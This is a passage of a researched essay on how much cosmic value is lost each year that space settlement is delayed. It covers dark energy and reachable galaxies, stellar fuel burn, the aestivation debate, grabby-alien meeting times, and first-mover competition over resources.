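The figure of 16.5 billion light years also depends on how dark energy behaves in the future. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. In the standard model, *w* is exactly −1 and the density of dark energy stays the same as space expands. According to Ord, if *w* instead stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If it rises above −1/3 and stays there, acceleration ends and the limit disappears. If it stays below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip".

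Waiting a year now shrinks the radius by one light year under any theory of dark energy, because the scale factor is 1 today by definition. The theory matters only because it determines *R*, the total distance that light can still travel. If *w* is permanently −0.9 and Ord's other numbers stay the same, *R* grows to about 19.4 billion light years and *k* falls to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With *w* at −1.1, *R* is about 14.3 billion light years and *k* is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. For *k* to be as high as one part in a billion, *R* would have to be only 3 billion light years.

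Since 2025 there have been serious hints that dark energy is weakening, largely from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which uses a telescope in Arizona to map nearly 50 million galaxies. Its first three years of data suggest that the expansion of the universe is still speeding up but that the acceleration is dwindling (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). The evidence is stronger when combined with data on the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) puts the combined result at 3.1σ. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a 3σ deviation about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5σ before claiming a discovery.

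Later results have stayed close to that level. The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, combined its own supernovae, galaxy positions and measurements of how gravity bends light with data from DESI and the microwave background. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) reports a deviation of 3.0σ. Leaving out one kind of evidence at a time gave results from 2.3σ to 3.2σ, so no single kind is responsible for the deviation.

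*Supernovae Unite* (2026) merges two large collections into a sample of 2,884 supernovae and finds a preference of 3.1σ or 3.3σ for changing dark energy, depending on the method. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises models for extra adjustable numbers, gives only a weak preference. The strength of the preference also depends on which supernovae are used, and *SPT-3G D1* (2026) finds that two of the three main samples now give less than 3σ when combined with DESI and updated microwave background data. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, calculates how small errors in supernova brightness could shift the fitted values of *w*, and therefore how well astronomers must calibrate their measurements to get reliable results.

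Experts disagree sharply about this. Schilling quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by the result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. DESI now has a map from five years of observations (Lee 2026, *The Largest 3D Map of the Universe Is Shaking Cosmology*), which may help settle the matter. In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul went further and suggested that the expansion isn't accelerating at all. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, and Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) both describe that suggestion as a false alarm.

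Even if the hints are right, they don't say how far ships could go. The surveys measure how the universe expanded in the past, and the reach of a ship depends on how it will expand in the future. Most of the analyses use the formula

*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*),

where *w*₀ is the value today and *w*ₐ describes how it changes as space grows. Abbott and colleagues find *w*₀ = −0.82 and *w*ₐ = −0.63. Put future values of *a* into the formula, and *w* rises past −1/3 when cosmic distances are about 1.8 times what they are now. By the time distances have tripled, *w* is above 0.4, higher than for light. *ΛCDM* (2025), a critical look at this way of fitting the data, points out that in such fits *w* heads towards large positive values. The formula is a convenient summary of past measurements, and there is little reason to trust it that far ahead.

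*Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) uses a model in which dark energy settles down more gently. The model fits the same kinds of data, and its expansion stops accelerating between 27 and 92 billion years from now, depending on the version. Space then keeps expanding for ever at a slowing rate, and there is no event horizon. A ship travelling at a steady speed could eventually reach any galaxy, no matter when it left, so no galaxy would pass out of reach.

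Waiting would still put some resources out of reach in that case. Ord notes that most matter may decay before ships could reach the remotest places, and that other civilisations may already be there. The reachable region would then be limited by a deadline for arrival instead of a horizon. For deadlines in the next few tens of billions of years, *k* would still be around two parts in 10 billion, because weaker dark energy would have little time to change how far ships can travel. For much later deadlines, *k* would be lower.

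If dark energy weakens and the universe eventually collapses, each year of delay could lose a larger share of the future. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) examined one specific model and found a 93.8 percent preference for a future in which the energy of empty space turns negative, which might lead to such a collapse. People would then have a fixed end date. A rough estimate of the loss can ignore the changing distances and assume that value depends on how many galaxies people use and for how long. With *T* years left, the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of *T* and the time for using them grows with *T*, so the total value grows with the fourth power of *T*, and a year of delay loses 4/*T* of it. If the collapse were 20 billion years away, the loss would be one part in 5 billion, the same as Ord's figure for constant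 dark energy. The loss would reach one part in a billion only if the collapse came within 4 billion years.

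## Stars that burn while no one uses them

The galaxies that stay within reach during a delay also lose fuel, because their stars keep burning it and nearly all of the light disappears into empty space. How much this matters depends on what people could otherwise have done with the fuel.

The Sun has a mass of 1.989 × 10³⁰ kilograms and radiates 3.839 × 10²⁶ watts, according to Spanel Planetarium's *The Sun and Nuclear Fusion*. Dividing the power by the square of the speed of light shows that the Sun turns about 4.3 billion kilograms of mass into energy each second, or 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its total mass each year.

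A civilisation that could turn any matter entirely into energy would lose only the fraction of a star's mass that the star radiates during each year of delay. Fusion is much less efficient. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 0.7 percent more than the helium atom they form, and only this difference becomes energy. About three-quarters of the Sun's mass is hydrogen, so fusing all of it would release about half a percent of the Sun's mass as energy. The Sun radiates roughly 10⁻¹¹ of that energy each year.

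Left alone, the Sun will never burn most of that hydrogen, because only its core is hot enough. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) gives it about 5 billion more years on the main sequence, the long stable period in which a star fuses hydrogen in its core. The model in *Solar structure and evolution* (2020) agrees, with hydrogen running out at the centre when the Sun is 9.5 billion years old, 4.9 billion years from now. People who could only catch sunlight would therefore lose about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of what remains each year. (The true fraction is a little lower, since the Sun will get brighter and will shine for a while afterwards as a red giant.)

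Getting at the unburnt hydrogen would mean taking the Sun apart. The Sun's escape speed is 618 kilometres per second, so lifting a kilogram of gas off its surface takes about 1/3,000 of the energy that fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases. The energy needed isn't prohibitive, though nobody knows how to build the equipment.

### The same sum for a galaxy

Natale, Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *A radiation transfer model for the Milky Way. II*, estimate that our galaxy's stars have a combined mass of 49 billion Suns. Their combined light output is less certain. *Global cosmic-ray related luminosity and energy budget of the Milky Way* (2010) uses 40 billion times the Sun's output and cites other estimates from 23 to 67 billion. At 40 billion, the stars give off about four-fifths as much light per kilogram as the Sun, so their yearly losses per kilogram are similar.

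| What people can use | Yearly loss, the Sun | Yearly loss, the Milky Way's stars |
|---|---|---|
| Starlight only | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All the fusion energy in the hydrogen | about 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| All the mass, turned into energy | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The starlight figure for the Milky Way uses an estimate from *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) that a typical star radiates about 0.07 percent of its mass over its lifetime. The figure slightly understates *k*, because the stars have already given off some of that light.

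Individual stars differ widely from this average. By a standard formula, a star with twice the Sun's mass stays on the main sequence for less than 2 billion years, and one with a fifth of the Sun's mass for about 560 billion. Heavy stars produce a disproportionate share of the light a galaxy wastes now, while small stars will emit most of theirs later. The waste is slowing. *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2015), a survey of more than 200,000 galaxies, found that the energy output of a given volume of the universe has fallen by about two-fifths in 2.3 billion years.

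The decline in starlight matters most for distant galaxies. If a voyage takes 10 billion years, people can't use any of the light the destination emits during that time, even if they leave now. If they leave a year later, they also lose the light from the first year after they would have arrived, when the galaxy will probably be dimmer than it is today.

Stars also contain only a small part of the potential fuel: 6 percent of ordinary matter, according to *Life Products of Stars*. Most of the rest is thin, hot gas around and between galaxies, although Fukugita and Peebles caution in *The Cosmic Energy Inventory* that they estimate the amount of this gas mainly by subtracting the other entries from the total. This gas isn't burning, and if people could gather and fuse it, the yearly loss would be less than one part in a trillion of the total fuel.

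Starlight is the only resource in the table that disappears about as fast as the galaxies do. If starlight were the only resource people could ever use, the two losses would add up to nearly 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year for stars like the Sun. That would shorten the universal pause that the other groups could justify when they are 90 percent sure about the wilderness group from about 650 million years to about 310 million.

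The wilderness group might lose more than that, depending on what it values. In about a billion years, the brightening Sun will kill all life on the Earth's surface. If the group cares about natural ecosystems on planets like ours, with no one adjusting the sunlight, each year of delay uses up about a billionth of such a planet's remaining habitable time, the same fraction as in Bostrom's estimate. The group could recover some of this loss by choosing planets around smaller, longer-lived stars.

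### Waiting for a colder universe

Some physicists and philosophers have argued that people could get more out of a resource by waiting to use it. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that living things in an ever-expanding universe could perform infinitely many calculations with a finite supply of energy if they hibernated for longer and longer periods. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* recounts that critics replied that deleting old information uses energy, so even a civilisation that hibernated might have only a finite number of thoughts.

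Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković accept that limit but think that patience could still pay extremely well. They call their proposal the aestivation hypothesis, after the habit some animals have of sleeping through hot summers. They offer it as a reason why we see no aliens: the aliens may have claimed their resources long ago and gone to sleep until the universe cools. The argument goes like this:

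1. Computers can in principle do most of their work reversibly, with no minimum energy cost. But they have to erase information to correct errors and to clear memory for reuse.
2. Erasing one bit costs at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the waste heat and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This minimum is called Landauer's limit.
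3. The coldest surroundings available everywhere are the cosmic microwave background, now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. It cools as space expands.
4. So a given amount of energy will pay for more erasures later.

The universe stops cooling after about 1.4 trillion years, at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because the event horizon gives off a very faint radiation. Landauer's limit will then be about 10³⁰ times lower than today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth alone, converted to energy and used at that temperature, would power more computation than the entire observable universe could if used now.

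They expect the practical gain to be smaller. Below about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, quantum effects cause more memory errors than heat does, so a civilisation might start work when the background cools to that temperature, in about 270 billion years. By Landauer's limit, each unit of energy would still support about 300 million times as much computation as it does now.

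If this is right, the usual calculation of the loss from delay is wrong for anyone who values computation, including the simulated lives in Bostrom's estimate. Keeping energy in storage for another year before using it would increase its value by about 6 or 7 parts in 100 billion. But uncollected fuel may burn away or pass out of reach before the universe cools, and galaxies become unreachable at nearly three times the rate at which stored energy gains value.

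### What the cold actually buys

The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson think the hypothesis gets the thermodynamics wrong. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), they object that a computer doesn't have to send its waste to the microwave background.

Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder. Erasing a random bit removes a little entropy from the computer's memory, and the laws of physics require at least as much to appear elsewhere. Any system that is less disordered than it could be can absorb some of that entropy. Physicists call this capacity negentropy, and one bit of it is enough to erase one bit of error, whatever the background temperature of the universe.

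Suppose a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one. It can run an engine on the heat that flows between them and use the engine to clear its memory, moving the entropy into the cold object. This works until both objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

*N* = (*S*<sub>max</sub> − *S*) / (*k*<sub>B</sub> ln 2),

where *S* is the entropy of the two objects at the start and *S*<sub>max</sub> is their entropy at the end. The temperature of the microwave background doesn't appear in the formula, so waiting for it to fall gains nothing. Landauer's limit still holds, but a civilisation with negentropy to spend doesn't have to pay the cost in the way that Sandberg and colleagues assume.

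Bennett and colleagues see no reason for a civilisation to go dormant yet, because the present universe is full of hot and cold things. They agree that waiting would help once a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it to a single temperature, since it could then exploit only the temperature difference between its own matter and the colder sky. Running its engine whenever the sky cooled slightly would gain it almost nothing after the first round, but if it waited for the sky to reach its final temperature, it could erase far more bits. The total would be roughly inversely proportional to that temperature.

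Even then, a civilisation with access to more matter could build an insulated box, trap some of the background radiation in it and use the box as its cold object. The entropy would stay under the civilisation's control, and using the box early would not sacrifice any later gain. So the cooling of the universe gives people an extra reason to take control of matter early, even matter that is useless as fuel.

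In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson compares the situation to savings "without any penalty for early withdrawal". He adds that computers waste less when they run slowly, which is a reason to start early and take each step slowly.

The objection seems right about the resources that exist today. Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised the original argument fairly, and that argument does depend on sending the entropy to the background. The objection is less clearly right about the far future. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model leaves out the thinning of the radiation as space expands, which could undermine their conclusions as well as those they criticise. They also doubt whether waiting would still be worthwhile in a more realistic model of the universe, even after all the matter had reached one temperature.

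### Bringing the fuel home

Both sides of this dispute recommend collecting resources early. In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Hooper (2018) describes how a civilisation might do this on an ambitious scale. It would spread out from the Local Group at up to a tenth of the speed of light and build a shell of collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, around each suitable star. It would then use the star's energy to move the star to the Local Group, where gravity can hold it against the expansion of space.

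A star like the Sun could reach about 1.2 percent of the speed of light after a billion years if all its output went into moving it. Reflecting its light in one direction would produce less than a hundredth of that speed, so the civilisation would have to throw some of the star's matter behind it. Very heavy stars would burn out on the way, and distant small ones would accelerate too slowly to escape the expansion of the universe. The best candidates have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass.

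Hooper finds that the civilisation could retrieve such stars from about 160 million light years away, or about 65 million if it never exceeded 1 percent of the speed of light. At the higher speed, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight 30 billion years from now as it otherwise would. If the civilisation started late, it would retrieve fewer stars, because cosmic expansion would have spread them out and some would have burned their fuel.

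The astronomer Avi Loeb doubts that moving stars is worthwhile. In *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018), he points out that we know of no technology for doing it and that Sun-like stars would burn out after about 10 billion years anyway. He suggests moving the civilisation to a large galaxy cluster instead, where gravity has already gathered the equivalent of a thousand Milky Ways. The nearest, Virgo, is only about 50 million light years away, and its smallest stars could keep people warm for up to 10 trillion years.

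Sandberg and colleagues consider bringing home matter of every kind. If colonists travelled out at the speed of light and used some of the mass they found to propel the rest back, they could increase the mass of a supercluster about 2,700 times. But only 7.7 percent of the mass within reach would arrive, and the gain would fall about a hundredfold if they couldn't use thin gas and dark matter to power the journey. A group that didn't mind where its resources were would do much better by leaving them in place and sending people or machines to them.

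### Collecting now and deciding later

These proposals separate a delay in collecting resources from a delay in using them. If nobody collects anything for a million years, about 0.02 percent of the galaxies pass out of reach, and the Sun-like stars in the rest give off about 0.02 percent of the light they have left. If machines set out at once but leave what they gather unused, the galaxies stay available and the machines can begin saving fuel as soon as they arrive. The wilderness group could then wait a million years for permission to use its share and lose very little, provided the machines kept it safe and eventually handed it over.

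But collecting fuel can also destroy what a group wants. A group that values computation would be happy with a store of cold hydrogen, but the wilderness group might want living planets under natural suns. Machines that took those suns apart to save the fuel would ruin that group's share. The best compromise might be to claim the wilderness group's galaxies without touching them. This would prevent the loss from expansion, but the stars would keep burning unused, so the group would still bear the full loss of starlight.

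The groups would have to settle such details before launch. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilisation may be unable to renegotiate its plans once its ships have left, so it should leave room for alternatives if it is unsure of its values. For the wilderness group, this could mean sending machines with orders to guard its galaxies and dismantle nothing until a message arrives from home. Machines sent to the furthest galaxies would need different orders, because no message could ever reach them.

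## Other civilisations that settle first

The calculations so far assume that no other civilisation will settle the galaxies. If another civilisation is already spreading towards us, it could occupy a galaxy billions of years before the expansion of space carried it out of our reach. The yearly loss would then depend mostly on how soon the two civilisations met. Nobody has seen any sign of such a civilisation, so researchers have to use indirect evidence to estimate when they would meet.

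### Grabby civilisations

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, began a series of models in which civilisations appear at random places and spread outwards in spheres. The version in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) has two essential unknowns, the speed of expansion and the rate at which expanding civilisations appear. That rate follows the formation of Earth-like planets, with a lag of several billion years for intelligent life to evolve.

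In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) replace the planet-formation history with a simple power law. They model "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a constant speed, visibly change the space they occupy, prevent anyone like us from evolving there, and stop only where they meet each other. The model has three parameters.

The power in the power law, *n*, is the number of "hard steps" needed to evolve a technological species. There may be several, each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes all of them within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. On a planet that succeeds, the steps and the time left over at the end all tend to be about equally long, so Earth's history can be used to estimate *n*. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left out of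 a habitable period of about 5.4 billion, which suggests four steps. But life appeared only about 400 million years after the planet became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a cautious middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

The second number sets how common grabby civilisations are. To estimate it, Hanson and colleagues treat today's date as a random draw from the dates when such civilisations begin. They argue that this works even if humanity never expands, just as someone on a strange planet who judges that they could jump 1.3 metres learns something about its gravity whether or not they jump.

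The third is the speed of expansion, which Hanson and colleagues infer from the fact that we see no other civilisations. In their model, grabby civilisations already hold a third to a half of the universe when a typical new one begins. If they spread slowly, we should see their territories, most of which would look far bigger than the full moon. If they spread at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from their territory, so few observers see them coming. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

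With these estimates, each grabby civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, well under 1 percent of the affectable universe. If our descendants became a grabby civilisation, they would meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *Scientists model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) gives a round figure of a billion years.

### Where the border falls

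Suppose two civilisations spread towards each other at the same speed *s* and would meet *m* years from now. If ours sets out *T* years late, the other keeps advancing and they meet *T*/2 years later. By then our ships will have travelled for *m* − *T*/2 years instead of *m*, so the border is closer to home by *sT*/2, half the distance they could have covered during the delay.

If the same thing happens in every direction, the volume we end up with shrinks to (1 − *T*/2*m*)³ of what it would have been. For a short delay the loss is about 1.5*T*/*m*, which gives

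*k* = 1.5 / *m*.

With a meeting time of a billion years, *k* is 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, about eight times the loss to cosmic expansion. The speed at which civilisations spread cancels out of *k*. It doesn't affect the meeting time in the model either, because slower civilisations would be correspondingly closer together.

The next table covers a range of meeting times. The last column shows how long all the groups could justify pausing, on the same assumptions as before, if they are 90 percent sure about the wilderness group.

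| Time until meeting | Yearly fractional loss | Loss from a million-year pause | Longest justified pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million years | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 23% | 460,000 years |
| 190 million years | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8% | 15 million years |
| 490 million years | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.3% | 38 million years |
| 1 billion years | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.15% | 77 million years |
| 2.2 billion years | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.07% | 170 million years |

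Most of these meeting times come from two scenarios that Hanson and colleagues report in detail. With a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the results runs from 490 million to 2.2 billion years. With a power of 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, it runs from 190 million to 880 million years. The 6-million-year meeting time has a 1 percent chance in the second scenario, and its row is the only one in which a million-year reflection would be too long.

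In this model, a civilisation gains very little territory by rushing to settle. If it has a billion years until it meets another civilisation, it can reflect for a million years before setting out and still get 99.85 percent of the territory it would have had. This weakens the worry that a crowded universe would end up controlled by whoever reflected least.

The formula is only a rough guide. It leaves out the expansion of space, which would raise *k* by a few percent for a meeting a billion years away. It is exact only along the straight line between the two starting points, and the border moves further elsewhere. But *m* is the time until we meet our first neighbour, and our borders with later ones would shift by a smaller fraction. The formula also assumes that everyone keeps what they hold when they meet. Hanson and colleagues make no prediction about what happens after that, and if the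 neighbours fight, a late start could lead to much larger losses.

### Is anyone there?

Hanson and colleagues' strongest argument for grabby civilisations is that humanity seems to have arrived early. Most stars are smaller than the Sun and last longer, some about two thousand times longer. If their planets can support advanced life, and if evolving it takes several hard steps, more than 99 percent of civilisations should appear after today. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are here now, because they would soon fill the universe and leave no room for later ones.

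The date has other possible explanations. Planets around small stars may be poor places for complex life, or there may be very few hard steps. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) used a model without the power law and found that humanity would be only slightly earlier than average even if no civilisation ever expanded.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may be no hard steps. They suggest that complex life had to wait for the Earth's surface to become suitable for it, and that humans appeared roughly when conditions first allowed. They offer this as a testable alternative to the older model, not a refutation of it. If they are right, our early appearance is much less puzzling, but other civilisations could still exist. Species like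 ours would be a likely outcome on suitable planets, so there might be more of them.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) presents a newer model without hard steps. It assumes only that galaxies produce something that spreads, such as self-copying probes, at a constant rate, and that this spread has a given speed and an earliest starting date. At a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced such a thing. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

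Kipping doesn't predict when we would meet anyone and warns against carrying the model far into the future. If we carry it forward only a billion years from a half-full universe, a still-empty galaxy has roughly a one-in-five chance of being overrun. That is close to the odds in the slower of the two scenarios above, so the estimate of *k* doesn't depend entirely on hard steps, though it does require expanding civilisations to be common enough to fill much of the universe.

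Other civilisations may not exist. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that people expect a crowded universe because they multiply best guesses for very uncertain quantities. In their toy example, the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. If the factors vary across that range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time, because several factors are sometimes low at once.

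Real uncertainty is far wider, especially about how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues, using their own estimates of that uncertainty, put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 38 percent before accounting for the fact that we have seen no other civilisations. Accounting for it raises the chance to between 39 and 85 percent, depending on how strong that evidence is taken to be. The 85 percent figure assumes that other civilisations would have settled our part of the galaxy by now. These estimates cover civilisations that exist now, and one that arises in a billion years could still take some of the territory we wanted.

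Part of the disagreement is about how to reason from our own existence. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to theories on which there are more observers in our situation. The self-sampling assumption gives more weight to theories on which our situation is more typical of the observers who exist. Tristan Cook ran a similar model with both assumptions in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Under the self-indication assumption, we almost certainly have grabby neighbours, while under the self-sampling assumption there is about an 85 percent chance that we don't.

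Cook's second result depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars are habitable. In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson objects that Cook's starting assumptions favour a limit of around 10 billion years on how long planets stay habitable, when half of all planets last more than 5 trillion years. But he accepts that either a short limit or a small number of hard steps would explain our early arrival without grabby civilisations. So our early arrival is weak evidence for such civilisations until astronomers know more about planets around small stars.

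The lack of visible civilisations isn't conclusive either. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expanding civilisations would be easy to see. If they can spread without visibly changing their galaxies, we can't infer from not seeing them that they travel fast. This would make little difference to *k*, since the speed cancels out, but it would remove one reason for thinking that nobody is nearby.

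Uncertainty about whether we are alone has little effect on *k* for a group that values every galaxy equally. If we are alone, people can reach about 20 billion galaxies and lose about four for each year they wait. If we have neighbours, people will end up with at most 30 million and lose one every few decades. At even odds, the group should expect about 10 billion galaxies and a yearly loss of about two, so *k* is again roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbours would add as much to the expected loss as the expansion of space does only if the chance that we are alone were as low as about 1 percent.

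### What the neighbours would do with them

A galaxy that our neighbours settle first may still have value. Let *g* be its value in their hands as a fraction of its value in ours. The yearly loss is then (1 − *g*) × *k*. If *k* is 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ and the neighbours would do 80 percent as much good with the galaxy as we would, the loss is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If they would do as much harm as we would do good, the loss is 2*k*, or 3 × 10⁻⁹.

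The online essay *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources* applies this thought to human extinction. It estimates that if humanity never expanded, other civilisations would eventually take 84 percent of the resources we would have had, or 64 percent on more conservative assumptions. If they would use those resources about as well as we would, ensuring that humanity reaches the stars matters much less than ensuring that it behaves well there. However, the estimate relies on a decision theory in which your choice also counts as the choice of every exact copy of you in a vast universe. If you consider only the direct effects of your own choice, the essay finds that most of those resources would probably go unclaimed.

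Nobody has much evidence about *g*. The essay starts from the view that humanity is probably a typical civilisation, so others may have values about as good as ours. But *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises the possibility that space colonisation by aliens or runaway AI would be worse in expectation than colonisation by our descendants.

The human groups would disagree about *g* even if they knew exactly what the other civilisations were like. Grabby civilisations prevent species like ours from evolving in their territory, and they might do it by dismantling stars or sterilising planets. The wilderness group would consider that a disaster in addition to the loss of the galaxies, so its *g* could be well below zero. The other groups think that wild nature contains terrible suffering, so they might consider it a benefit.

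## One value system waits while others settle

The losses calculated so far apply only if no group sets out early. If the other groups settle while the wilderness group waits, their ships are a greater threat to its share than the expansion of space is.

Suppose the wilderness group is due 10 percent of the affectable universe, or about 2 billion galaxies, but the others exclude it for 1,000 years before deciding they were wrong. The amount it then gets depends on what the others did during that time.

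The other groups might have settled on everyone's behalf, sending ships in all directions and holding one galaxy in ten in trust for the wilderness group. Because the ships left on time, the exclusion puts no extra galaxies out of reach. No ship can travel more than 1,000 light years during the 1,000-year exclusion, so the wilderness group loses only the use of its share of the nearest stars for up to 1,000 years.

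They might instead have left one galaxy in ten alone, so that the wilderness group has to send its own ships once they admit it. If its galaxies are spread over the same distances as everyone else's, expansion then removes 1,000 × *k*, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, of its share, which is about 360 galaxies out of 2 billion.

Or the others might have reserved nothing and settled wherever they liked. If all ships travel at the same speed, the wilderness group's ships reach every galaxy 1,000 years after the others' ships, and the group gets nothing unless someone gives up territory.

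| What the others do with the group's 10 percent | Its loss after 1,000 years | Its loss after a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Settle it and hold it in trust | Temporary use of the nearest stars | Temporary use of stars in and around the Milky Way |
| Leave it unsettled | 360 galaxies | 360,000 galaxies |
| Take it for themselves | Everything | Everything |

If the others take the wilderness group's share for themselves while it waits, the expected loss from waiting is *p* × *V*, however short the wait. Here *V* and *L* measure how much better or worse the galaxies would be in the group's hands than in the others'. If *L* equals *V*, the others can justify waiting only if they think the group probably doesn't deserve its share. If they instead leave its galaxies unsettled, they can justify a 1,000-year wait on a one-in-5-million chance that the group doesn't deserve them.

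### Racing to arrive first

A group that leaves late could still arrive first if its ships are faster. If the others travel at 50 percent of the speed of light and the wilderness group travels at 51 percent, it makes up the lost 1,000 years after about 26,000 light years and reaches almost every other galaxy first. Even if the early ships travel at 99 percent of the speed of light, fast enough pursuers can catch them within about 100,000 light years. To stay ahead to the edge of the affectable universe, the early ships would have to travel within about 6 parts in 100 million of the speed of light, which takes nearly 500 times as much energy per kilogram as travelling at 99 percent.

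The wilderness group can't count on this, because the others would have had 1,000 years to improve their own ships. But the possibility gives everyone a reason to race. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that people who can keep whatever they grab might waste resources pushing ever more probes closer to the speed of light. Forethought doesn't know how much of a star's energy anyone could burn this way, but in the worst case the race would use up a lot of the value they were racing for. People would have less reason to hurry if arriving first at a galaxy didn't let them keep it.

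### Whether enough is left to give back

The case for waiting began with the claim that the others can grant the share later if they turn out to be wrong. Physically, a delay of a thousand years makes almost no difference to whether they can. In that time they could use only stars within 1,000 light years. Near the Sun there is about one star for every 250 cubic light years, and fewer above and below the disc of the galaxy, so that region holds roughly ten million. Ord's lowest estimate for the affectable universe is 10²¹ stars. The others could therefore use at most about one star in 100 trillion, which leaves more than enough for the wilderness group's share of one in ten.

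The ships already on their way don't prevent restitution either. If they travel at 99 percent of the speed of light, a radio message that leaves home 1,000 years after them will overtake them about 100,000 light years out, and will reach any galaxy beyond that distance before they do. The senders could tell the ships to hand over one galaxy in ten, and could include instructions for the ecosystems that the wilderness group wants. Nobody would have built anything in those galaxies yet, so there would be nothing to tear down.

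A much longer exclusion would also leave many galaxies untouched. Even at the speed of light, the others would need nearly 60 billion years to reach 90 percent of the galaxies reachable now. But by then, only ships that had left long before could reach the rest, and a message from home could no longer catch most of those ships.

Other resources can't make up for some losses. If the others took apart a nearby planet with its own life, the wilderness group might not accept another planet, or another galaxy, in exchange. But nearly all of the group's share depends on whether the people who have claimed the galaxies will give them up.

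### Why early owners might keep everything

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) considers it reasonably likely that space will be divided by "seizers keepers", a rule under which the first country or company to seize a resource keeps it indefinitely. The seizing would start in the solar system. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so anyone who could collect the rest would soon have a far larger economy than anyone who couldn't.

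Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how taking resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. A country far ahead in technology might produce 90 percent of the world's output. Normally its rivals would catch up once it had invented nearly everything there was to invent. But if it takes 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, its rivals will have only a tenth of the energy and materials even after they match its technology.

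That argument assumes only that countries take resources in proportion to the size of their economies. It is less clear that a country with 60 percent of the world's output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system, because the others would foresee this and resist. The leader would also struggle to reach 60 percent of output if its rivals could buy, copy or steal its inventions.

An EA Forum post, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, makes a stronger claim about the first mover's advantage. It considers a swarm of solar collectors whose energy is used to build more collectors. The swarm grows slowly at first and then very quickly. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury, 99 percent of the material comes in the last four of the 31 years. According to the post, a rival that started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch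 up, which means $40 billion if the first mover invested $500 million. Rivals could also build closer to the Sun and block each other's sunlight, which might leave only one winner.

Launch capacity could matter even sooner. In November 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter summarised a podcast on whether SpaceX's new Starship rocket could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then keep its rivals out of space. Those rivals might respond by jamming or hacking US satellites, blinding them with lasers or attacking US launch sites. Avi Parrack, a podcast guest and former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the capability to exclude rivals but not use it.

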